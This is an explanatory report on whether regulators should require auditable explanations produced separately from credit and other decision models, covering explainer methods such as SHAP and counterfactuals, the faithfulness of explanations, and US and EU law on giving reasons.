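# Should regulators require auditable explanations generated separately from the decision-making model?

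## What a separately generated explanation is

When a lender in the United States refuses someone a loan, the law requires it to send an adverse action notice, a letter stating the main reasons. The refusal may rest on a machine learning model that estimates the applicant's risk of default and compares it with a cut-off. The model outputs only a number, so the lender needs another procedure to supply the reasons. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes one developed at Wells Fargo. It compares the refused applicant with someone the model would approve, then divides the difference between their scores among the items in the file, such as card balances and the length of the credit history. The letter lists the items with the largest shares. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*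 (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that the bank later filed a patent application for the procedure.

The decision model is the system whose output makes or recommends a decision. A separate explanation is an account of that decision produced by any other procedure or system, usually afterwards. Researchers call such an explanation "post-hoc" and the procedure that produces it an explainer. Insurers, hospitals and public bodies divide the work between a decision model and an explainer. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks now let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

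A separately generated explanation is auditable if an outsider can check it against what the decision model did. Requiring such explanations is appealing partly because it is practical. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) note in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a company can add an explainer to a model of any complexity without disclosing the model. But an explainer can name the wrong reasons even when nobody intends to deceive.

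### Four ways of getting reasons

A lender can do without a second system if it uses an interpretable model, one simple enough in form that a person can read how its inputs produce its output. A familiar example is the traditional credit scorecard, in which each item in the file adds or subtracts points. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that any single definition of "interpretable" will fit every field, but describes the usual approach as constraining the model's form, for example by using few inputs or requiring that the predicted risk never falls as a given input rises. If the model adds up weighted inputs, the lender can calculate the reasons for a refusal. Each input's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and that of an approved comparison case, though somebody still has to choose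 the comparison case. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs testing. Researchers had made that claim for attention mechanisms (the parts of a language model that weight the words of its input) before later work cast doubt on it.

If the decision model is too complex to read, the lender can run an explainer on it. The explainer takes one applicant's data and the decision, probes the decision model, and returns an explanation, such as a ranked list of inputs.

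A language model can also write the reasons for another system's decision. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), one model flags bank accounts that may be passing on criminal money. An explainer computes 280 attributions for each flagged account, and a language model turns the ten largest into a narrative for the bank's analysts. The language model in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) works from a similar table of attributions and revises its text after feedback on faithfulness and coherence. A language model used this way may be given information that played no part in the decision. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the prompt contains the three largest attributions and a profile of the person, including protected attributes that the decision model did not use. *CredWise* (2026), a credit-risk system, shows its human reviewer passages of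 lending policy beside the score. Its designers deliberately kept the retrieval of these passages separate from the prediction model, so the passages had no influence on the score, even though they may read like reasons for it.

Finally, the same model may both make the decision and explain it. For example, a language model that reads a loan file can recommend refusing the loan and then write an explanation when asked.

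Accounts from explainers and from narrating language models are separate explanations. Reading an interpretable model directly does not produce a separate explanation, because the reasons are the steps of the calculation. A self-explaining model is harder to classify. It produces both the decision and the reasons, so the explanation is not strictly separate, but the reasons are still additional output, and their fluency is no evidence that the calculation ran as they describe. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) warns of over-reliance on explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

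### How explainers work

In their general form, explainers run cases through the decision model, record the outputs and build an explanation from the pattern, without looking inside the model. The most direct version is a stand-in model. The lender trains a short decision tree or list of rules to reproduce the decision model's outputs, then reads the tree or rules as the explanation.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates how the decision model behaves near a single case. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make many altered copies of the case by switching parts of it off at random. They run every copy through the decision model and weight each result by how close the copy is to the original. Then they fit a linear formula to the weighted results, with a cap on the number of inputs it may contain, and use its coefficients as the explanation.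 With 5,000 copies and a model made of 1,000 decision trees, this took under three seconds on a laptop. LIME can only explain a decision in terms of the parts it switches on and off. If those parts are patches of a picture, for example, no list of them can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide the gains of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the inputs and the gain is the difference between the applicant's score and the score of some baseline, a reference case or population. The explainer starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each switch. Because the movement can depend on the order, it averages over all orders. For input *i* the result is

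$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the full set of inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values. The square bracket is the movement when *i* joins the group. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

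Versions of the method differ in what they substitute for the inputs outside *S*. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses an average over a population, so the shares add up exactly to the difference between the average prediction and the applicant's. Nair and colleagues use the values of one approved reference applicant, so the shares add up exactly to the difference between the two applicants' predictions. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way to divide the difference so that the shares add up exactly, absent inputs get nothing, and an input's share never falls when its contribution grows.

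*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) applies the method to six blocks of related credit data, which takes 64 runs of the model for each reference case. It points out that shares which add up exactly do not show that the reference was the right one. A large share for the revolving credit block also does not show whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit, so it does not settle which reason a notice has to name.

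A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was denied a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been offered one with £45,000. The method keeps the decision model fixed and searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that produces the desired output.

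The counterfactual depends on how one chooses to define "close." One of Wachter and colleagues' test models predicted law students' grades from an earlier grade average, an entrance exam score and race. For a black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, a plain squared distance produced a counterfactual with a grade average of 5.3, well outside the expected range, and an almost unchanged exam score. When they scaled each input by how much it typically varies, the grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score rose to 33.5. Both versions also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the model depended on race. But they point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

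There is rarely just one counterfactual. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person.

### One refusal, two correct accounts

Suppose a lender's model estimates each applicant's default risk from card balances and length of credit history, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%.

| Applicant's file | Estimated default risk | Decision |
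|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5% | Approve |
| High card balances only | 10% | Approve |
| Short credit history only | 15% | Approve |
| Both problems | 40% | Refuse |

An applicant has both problems. Take the 5% case as the baseline. If the short history comes first, it raises the risk from 5% to 15%, and the balances then raise it from 15% to 40%. If the balances come first, they raise it from 5% to 10%, and the history then raises it from 10% to 40%. History therefore adds 10 points in one order and 30 in the other, an average of 20. Balances add 25 or 5, an average of 15. The shares sum to 35, the whole distance from 5% to 40%. (Nair and colleagues solve the general two-factor case with the same four runs of the model, though they prefer to divide log-odds rather than percentage points. Here that would give history 59% of the total instead of 57%.)

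A search for counterfactuals finds two. The applicant's risk would have been 15% with lower balances and 10% with a longer history, and either change alone would have led to approval.

Both accounts are correct, but an applicant would act on them differently. A letter based on the Shapley values puts the short credit history first, so the applicant may wait years for it to lengthen when paying down the cards would have been enough. The counterfactual shows the quicker remedy but not that history weighed more. Neither account shows that the two problems together add 20 points more than the sum of what each adds alone. The Shapley calculation splits those 20 points evenly, raising history's contribution from 10 points to 20 and the balances' from 5 to 15.

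### Faithfulness and fidelity

An explanation is faithful if it names what the decision model's output depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Training a text generator on human-written explanations makes its explanations plausible but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but wrong explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

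Fidelity, which is how often a stand-in model gives the same output as the decision model, is easier to measure. Rudin objects that a stand-in with 90% fidelity is wrong about one case in ten, and people reading an explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases. Her more important point is that even near-perfect fidelity would not show that the stand-in reaches its outputs the same way the decision model does. For example, a decision model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the datasets she has worked with, so a stand-in could match the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, an input that the decision model never received.

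The loan example has a milder version of the problem. Suppose LIME gives almost no weight to the case with neither problem, because it is furthest from the refused applicant. The fitted formula then assigns 30 points to history and 25 to balances. It has perfect fidelity because it matches the lender's decision in all four rows of the table, but it also gives an applicant with neither problem a default risk of minus 15%. The formula is accurate near the refused applicant, which is all LIME is designed to provide, but a reader who took it for a description of the whole model would be badly wrong.

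"Faithful" is also incomplete as a requirement. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so it needs a definite claim to be accurate about, and a bare list of reasons does not supply one. Suppose a notice gives only "short credit history". This is true if it means that the refusal depended on the short history, but false if it means that the short history was enough for a refusal. Without that problem the risk falls from 40% to 10%, yet an applicant with that problem alone gets the loan. Researchers have built measures of faithfulness on each of these interpretations, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that the measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that an explanation's use has to determine which claim it makes. A rule that required only "faithful reasons" would leave that choice to the lender.

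### Who reads the explanation

Wachter and colleagues list three things that a person affected by a decision may want from an explanation: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change for a better result next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, observe that advice on changing one's circumstances assumes the decision is correct, whereas someone contesting it suspects that it is wrong. "Pay down your cards" is good advice for the applicant in the example, but it is useless if the balances belong to a stranger with the same name. In that case, the applicant needs to see the figures the lender used.

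A professional who uses the system still has to make a judgement. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose software suggests flu, listing sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The doctor can check the list against medical knowledge and the patient, then decide whether to rely on the suggestion. The doctor needs to know whether the output rests on sensible grounds in this case, and is not seeking a remedy. The doctor can also expect some good faith because, as Bordt and colleagues argue, the company that builds a diagnostic tool and the doctors who use it want the same thing. A bank's interests differ from those of an applicant it has refused, and it has little incentive to offer real insight because it knows the applicant may use the explanation against it.

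The examiner, who may be a regulator, an auditor or an expert acting for the person affected, has to determine whether the explanations correspond to the decision model at all. This takes many cases rather than one letter, and the company that supplies the explanations may object. Bordt and colleagues point out that even the most basic check requires the examiner to run their own cases through the decision model. For the loan above, that means obtaining all four rows of the table, three of which describe people other than the applicant.

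## What credit and data protection law requires

Credit law in the United States and data protection law in the European Union both entitle a refused applicant to an accurate account of the decision. Neither requires anyone to check the account before the applicant receives it, though a regulator or court can examine the reasons later if the case reaches them.

### The American duty to give reasons

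The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age. It also requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit, close an account, worsen its terms or decline to raise a limit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, sets out this duty in section 1002.9 of its Regulation B. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state its principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender breaks the rule if it says only that the applicant didn't reach the qualifying score.

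An inaccurate explanation defeats both main aims of the duty to give reasons, as the CFPB described them in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). Lenders who know they will have to explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who learn the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake in their file.

CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the section, requires the reasons a lender gives to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must name every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. If one item in the file, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the letter must name that item.

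This requires a faithful explanation, but not a detailed one. The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The commentary does not set a number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

The commentary is stricter about where the reasons come from. Some lenders score an application and then have a loan officer review it. If the application fails on its score, the reasons must come from the score. If it passes and the officer refuses it, they must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses the application, the letter must draw on both. A language model that writes the letter from the whole file may put high card balances first because they sound like a good reason to refuse a loan. If the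 application passed the score and the officer looked only at the applicant's employment record, that reason is false even if the balances are reported accurately.

### Two lawful answers to the same question

When a lender refuses an applicant based on a points score, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for the refusal. Both look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The lender may use the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or the average for all applicants. The commentary also accepts any other method that produces results substantially similar to either.

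The choice can change the answer. Suppose a scorecard awards points for card balances, credit history and income, and the pass mark is 100.

| | Card balances | Credit history | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Average at or just above the pass mark | 35 | 30 | 40 | 105 |
| Applicant's shortfall from that average | 15 | 20 | 10 | 45 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 32 | 41 | 118 |
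| Applicant's shortfall from that average | 25 | 22 | 11 | 58 |

The applicant's main problem is a short credit history when compared with people who barely passed, but high card balances when compared with everyone. People who barely passed also tend to have fairly high balances, so the applicant's balances stand out less among them.

With three factors, the lender could list all three. On a scorecard with a dozen or more items, the choice of average can decide which items are among the four reasons usually given. That also weakens the ban on leaving out a principal reason, because which reasons are principal depends on the comparison. The commentary doesn't require the lender to tell the applicant which comparison it made. The applicant also can't learn from the top reason what would have been enough to pass. Raising the history to the near-pass average brings the total to 80, and raising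 the balances to the overall average brings it to 85, so the applicant would still fail in either case.

A scorecard is about the simplest interpretable model there is, so complexity is not to blame. The disagreement comes from the baseline, as it does with Shapley values, and on a scorecard the two official methods amount to Shapley values. If a model just adds up points, the share of factor *i* is

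$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B} g_i(b_i)$$

where $g_i(x_i)$ is the number of points the applicant gets for factor *i* and *B* is the comparison group. If *B* is all applicants, the formula gives the shortfalls in the last row of the table, with a minus sign. If *B* is the applicants at or just above the pass mark, it gives the other set.

The commentary fits machine learning models much less well, because its methods require each factor to have its own score. In the earlier loan example, a short history has no single score because its effect depended on the balances. The lender first has to run an explainer to produce a number for each factor. It is hard to say whether the results are "substantially similar" to those of the official methods, since nobody can run those methods on that model. A lender could defend an attribution that compares the applicant with the average applicant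 as the natural extension of one method, and an attribution that uses a barely approved applicant instead as the extension of the other. The two attributions could then differ, just as the two methods do on the scorecard.

### Reasons for the score and reasons for the refusal

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) imposes a duty that is easy to confuse with ECOA's. Anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report and uses a credit score in doing so must disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives the statutory definition of key factors as all the relevant elements or reasons that lowered the person's score, in order of their effect on it. The list is generally limited to four factors, with a fifth allowed if the number of credit inquiries is a key factor. Because FCRA requires this order, the choice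 of baseline matters even when the list is complete, but the definition does not mention a baseline.

The key factors explain the credit score, which may be only one input to the lender's model. An applicant whose score was decent despite a few late payments could be refused a loan because the lender's model gave great weight to a recent change of job. The late payments would then be a key factor in the score but not the reason for the refusal. Under the commentary, disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA.

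ECOA binds only creditors, whereas the FCRA duty also covers insurers, landlords and employers who act on consumer reports. Under the FCRA, an insurer that rejects someone based on its own model's output must therefore accurately disclose the credit score it used, but need not explain how the model weighed that score against other factors.

### What the withdrawn circulars added

The CFPB issued two circulars on how the ECOA duty applies to complex models. In the 2022 circular, it concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm so opaque that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions, and that failing to understand one's own methods is no defence. The CFPB noted in a footnote that post-hoc explanations, which are generated separately from the model, only approximate it. It added that lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations",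 and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

Under that footnote, a lender relying on an explainer would have needed evidence that the explainer accurately described the lender's model. Without that evidence, the lender would have had to choose a different model. The circular did not describe a test, set a pass mark, or require anyone outside the lender to look at the results.

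In its 2023 circular, the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons, and can't tick the nearest one on its sample checklist if it isn't the real reason. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rule, even if the lender believes that profession matters because it predicts income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the letter would need to give details such as the type of shop or the goods. A label such as "revolving credit", from an attribution method that groups related inputs, could also be too vague.

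The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center's online library entry, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), records the withdrawal of the earlier one. Withdrawing them has less practical effect than it may seem to, because the circulars never had the force of law. The 2023 circular was, by its own terms, a general statement of policy that imposed no legal requirements on outsiders. The requirement to give accurate reasons comes from the statute, Regulation B and the commentary, which still bind lenders. A court or a state attorney general could still reason that a lender cannot "accurately describe" its factors with an explainer it has never tested, but would now have to do so without a federal regulator's statement in support.

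### Who checks a lender's reasons

The CFPB lists itself, state attorneys general, state regulators, the federal bank supervisors, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission as enforcers of consumer finance law, and ECOA also lets applicants sue. None of them has to examine an explainer before a lender starts using it, or at any set time afterwards. An applicant deciding whether to sue has only the lender's letter, which need not mention how the lender picked the reasons.

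Bank supervision comes closest to a standing check. For 15 years American banks worked under guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from models that are wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly replaced that guidance. The OCC's version is *Model Risk Management* (2026), bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Reserve's is SR 26-2. The new guidance still describes model validation and monitoring, but it sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's bulletin also rescinded its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models.

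Whether the new guidance covers an explainer depends on how the explainer works. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A Shapley calculation arguably fits this definition. A fixed table that translates the model's top factors into standard phrases looks like a rule-based process, which the definition excludes. A language model that drafts the letter is generative AI, and the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast. A bank could therefore follow the guidance in full and validate its credit model thoroughly without ever testing the system that writes the reasons.

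*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit language models but wrong not to replace it. It predicts that examiners will keep asking questions anyway. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had found that the old guidance was effectively a rule.

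On 4 November 2026, the OCC partly filled this gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. (The title uses a recent executive order's term for what earlier law called artificial intelligence.) The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, and mainly addresses the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Its sixteen components include documentation, auditability and independent challenge. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that banks' legal duties stay the same and that the OCC recognises that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. It also stresses that the framework creates no enforceable standards and no new expectations of banks. Examiners may therefore ask how a bank knows that its letters are accurate, but they are not required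 to.

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework does not address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. ECOA already largely requires such explanations, but the audits would be new and would address the actual weakness of the American rules.

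Lenders can test their explainers voluntarily. The *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) from FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, suggests validating the explanation technique in the setting where the lender will use it. This advice is sensible, because a technique that works on one model may fail on another, but it is not binding.

Regulation B used to recognise an effects test, under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it fell disproportionately on a protected group, even if the lender intended no discrimination. A CFPB rule ended the test from 21 July 2026. Lenders must still give reasons for refusals, but they now have less federal incentive to study whom their models refuse. The letters giving those reasons therefore matter more. If a model in effect relies on a forbidden characteristic and the explainer attributes the refusal to card balances,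 there is now one fewer way to find out.

State law may widen the duty to give reasons. In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed an act on the use of AI in consequential decisions, such as those on lending, insurance, housing, jobs and health care. As passed, it required a company that decided against someone to disclose the principal reasons and the part AI had played, and to let them correct the data and appeal. The legislature has since amended the act, and the amended version, not yet in force in December 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

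### European data protection law

Unlike ECOA, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers every sector, but the person has to ask for the information. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union have settled much of what this means for credit.

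The 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency (case C-634/21), concerned a woman whom a lender had refused a loan because of her SCHUFA score. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave her the number and a general outline but kept the weights secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, neither company might have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA had not made the lending decision and the lender did not know how the score was calculated. The judgment places the duty to explain with whoever runs the decision model.

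In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the court addressed what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. A complex formula she could not understand would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. The explanation must enable people to use their other GDPR rights, including the rights to state their case to a human being and to contest the decision.

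"Actually applied" means that the explanation must be true of the calculation that was made. A general explanation of how credit scores work does not meet this requirement, and neither does a plausible account that a second system produces without reference to the calculation. The court also suggested that telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result might be enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it differs from an American notice. For the applicant in the earlier loan example, who had high balances and a short credit history, an American lender could write only "card balances; length of credit history", while a European lender might write that lower balances would have led to approval.

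The court went further than anything in American credit law in allowing outsiders to check explanations. Companies often refuse to explain a score on the grounds that the method is a trade secret. The court held that a company making that claim must give the information to the data protection authority or the court hearing the dispute, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much to disclose. However, this happens only in a dispute, and the information is about the method. Reading it would not be enough to compare the explanation with the model's behaviour on other cases.

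### The new right in consumer credit

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive has given European borrowers more specific rights whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. They can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give the lender their own view and ask for a human review. These rights apply even if a bank employee signs off each score, whereas the GDPR provision may not, because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

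The directive does not prescribe a method for producing the explanation or require a test of its accuracy. An explanation of "the assessment" presumably has to describe the assessment that took place, and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment supports this reading, but the directive's wording is less direct than the American phrase about factors actually considered. Borrowers who doubt the explanation can ask for the review, but the lender conducts it.

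Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that the right should go further. He writes that telling a borrower that being 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection explains the decision in a technical sense but gives the borrower little to act on. He would read the law as also requiring a justification, meaning the legal and other grounds on which the lender can defend the refusal. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it.

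The proposal would appeal to anyone contesting a refusal, who needs to know whether the lender was entitled to refuse as well as which inputs moved the score. But it is risky when a separate system writes the explanation, because a language model can use the lender's policy and the applicant's file to write a plausible justification for almost any refusal, even if the decision model used neither. Górski asks for the justification in addition to the technical account. If a lender supplied only the justification, the stated reasons might not be the ones behind the decision.

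### The AI Act's explanation right and the missing records

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a general right to an explanation. It applies when a company or public body bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. People who consider that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes credit scoring, pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, and decisions on public benefits. Medical devices mostly fall under separate rules.

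Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski therefore concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive, not Article 86, governs credit scoring. That seems right for ordinary consumer loans but is less clear for mortgages, which the directive does not cover. Article 86 probably matters most where a person makes the final decision with a system's help and no sector-specific rule applies, as when a caseworker refuses a benefit after seeing a risk score. The GDPR right may not cover that case, since the decision is not solely automated.

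Article 86 requires an explanation to be "clear and meaningful". It does not explicitly require accuracy, although an explanation that gave the wrong "main elements" could hardly comply. Checking accuracy depends on other parts of the act, which require providers of high-risk systems to draw up technical documentation and to build systems that log events as they run. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date under *Article 113*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force days before that date, postponed the documentation and logging duties to 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers.

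Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that for sixteen months, people have a right to an explanation while nobody has a duty under the act to keep the records that could support one. The legislature said it delayed the record-keeping duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The act also gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to the documentation companies create under it, but that will not help much until companies have to create it. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them is also deferred, so someone may have a right to an explanation and no way of knowing it.

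The records matter most for AI agents, which reach a decision through a series of steps such as searching a database, calling a tool and drafting a result. Mahale illustrates this with an artificial chain of four steps. One is a retrieval that largely settles the outcome, one is a tool call that usually carries out what the retrieval found, and the other two have no effect. To find which step mattered, an investigator can change one step, rerun everything after it and see how much the outcome changes. On this chain, the method gives the first step, which has no effect, the same influence as the retrieval, because rerunning from the first step also reruns the retrieval with new random choices. If the investigator replays the original random choices instead, the first step correctly shows no influence, but this is possible only if somebody recorded those choices. Even with replay, the retrieval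 also shows no influence on about one run in ten, because its direct and indirect effects cancel out.

Mahale also compared two reasonable rules for naming the step responsible. One picks the point at which the outcome became inevitable, and the other picks the step whose own action made the largest difference. They named different steps on 52 of 60 runs. Like the two averages on the scorecard, the rules measure different things, and the act does not require a provider to state what its explanation measures.

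It is also unclear whom Article 86 protects before December 2027. The European Union's amended transitional rule exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the deferred provisions apply, unless the systems undergo significant design changes after that date. "Operators" includes the companies and public bodies that owe explanations under Article 86. Read literally, the rule would leave the new right with almost nothing to apply to, since every system now in use was on the market before the cut-off. The deferral of the article that classifies systems as high-risk supports this reading. But the legislature postponed specific parts of the act and left Article 86 on its original date, which would be odd if it meant the right to apply to almost nothing. Mahale treats the right as already in effect.

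The *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* allows people who believe that a company has broken it to complain to a market surveillance authority. An authority that takes up a complaint about an explanation this year would have to work from whatever records the company happened to keep. Under the transitional rule, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

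## The case for requiring a separate explanation

Neither American nor European law makes a lender show in advance that its explanations are accurate. One proposal for closing this gap is to regulate the explainer as a separate system. A lender could then use any decision model it liked, provided it also ran an explainer whose output others could check.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, made an early case for separate explanations in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. They looked at when American law makes people explain their decisions. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, for example, but nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness. Although the duty to explain varies a great deal, the content of the explanation varies much less. It should answer at least one of three questions: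 what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently.

A lender can answer all three questions without describing how its model works inside, just as a loan officer can answer them without knowing how their brain works. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore propose that regulators treat the explanation system as distinct from the AI system and hold it to its own standard.

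### What the explanation system must deliver

Their standard is that an explanation must predict what the decision model does, both for the applicant and for people slightly different from the applicant. If *f* is the decision model and *x* is the applicant's file, the explanation system supplies a readable rule $e_x$ such that

$$e_x(x')=f(x')\quad\text{for } x'=x \text{ and for every } x' \text{ close to } x$$

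They call this counterfactual faithfulness. In the earlier loan example, the lender refuses only applicants who have both high balances and a short credit history. Suppose the explainer supplies the rule "refuse anyone with a short history". The rule gives the right answer for the refused applicant, and if few people have a short history without high balances, it will match nearly all of the lender's past decisions. But if the applicant's file is run again without the high balances, the model approves the loan while the rule still predicts a refusal, so the rule fails the test. The rule "refuse anyone with both problems" passes because it correctly predicts the approval.

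This is stricter than measuring fidelity on past cases. It would also catch Rudin's stand-in that predicts rearrest from race, because changing only the person's race would change the stand-in's prediction but not the decision model's.

The test also identifies which individual explanations fail, so a lender could catch the wrong explanations that Rudin says readers can't spot. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that regulators might require explanations only some of the time, so that the model could use more complex logic in the few cases that need it. That would not work for American credit, where every refused applicant is entitled to reasons. The lender would have to pass the failed cases to a loan officer or a simpler model.

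*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) quotes a more fundamental objection from Rudin, that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model. This is true of an explanation of the whole model, but an applicant needs only an explanation of their own decision. "You would have been approved with lower balances" can be entirely true of one applicant while revealing very little about how the model treats anyone else.

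A harder problem is that the test only works on explanations that predict something, and a bare list of reasons predicts nothing. Regulators would also have to define "close". Doshi-Velez and colleagues would expect an explanation about an elderly, frail patient to hold for a similar patient who is less frail, but not for a young cancer patient. For a loan, regulators would have to say how large a change in income still counts.

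The proposal would also require companies to store the data from each decision so that someone could reconstruct it, and to list in advance the terms in which they may have to explain it. They would also have to collect protected characteristics such as race, because nobody can check whether a model has built a proxy for a characteristic that nobody recorded. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that the engineering would burden small companies most, and they don't want to require explanations from every system, such as a toaster.

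### Reasons that a person can use

Wachter and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering what an applicant could understand. They doubt that anyone could convey the logic of a neural network with more than ten million parameters to a layperson, since human working memory holds about seven items. They also warn that a legal duty to explain that logic could rule out many standard methods. A counterfactual explanation avoids the problem because it doesn't describe the model's logic.

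A counterfactual is also easy to verify, because anyone with access to the same model can check it by running one file.

Wachter and colleagues think that counterfactuals would help people contest decisions too. European law lets people correct inaccurate data, but when they wrote, they found no duty on companies to say which data had mattered. Someone might have to look through tens of thousands of records for the mistake. An applicant who learns that the refusal turned on low income can go straight to the income figure. (A counterfactual may still leave out the item that was wrong, which limits its use for this purpose.)

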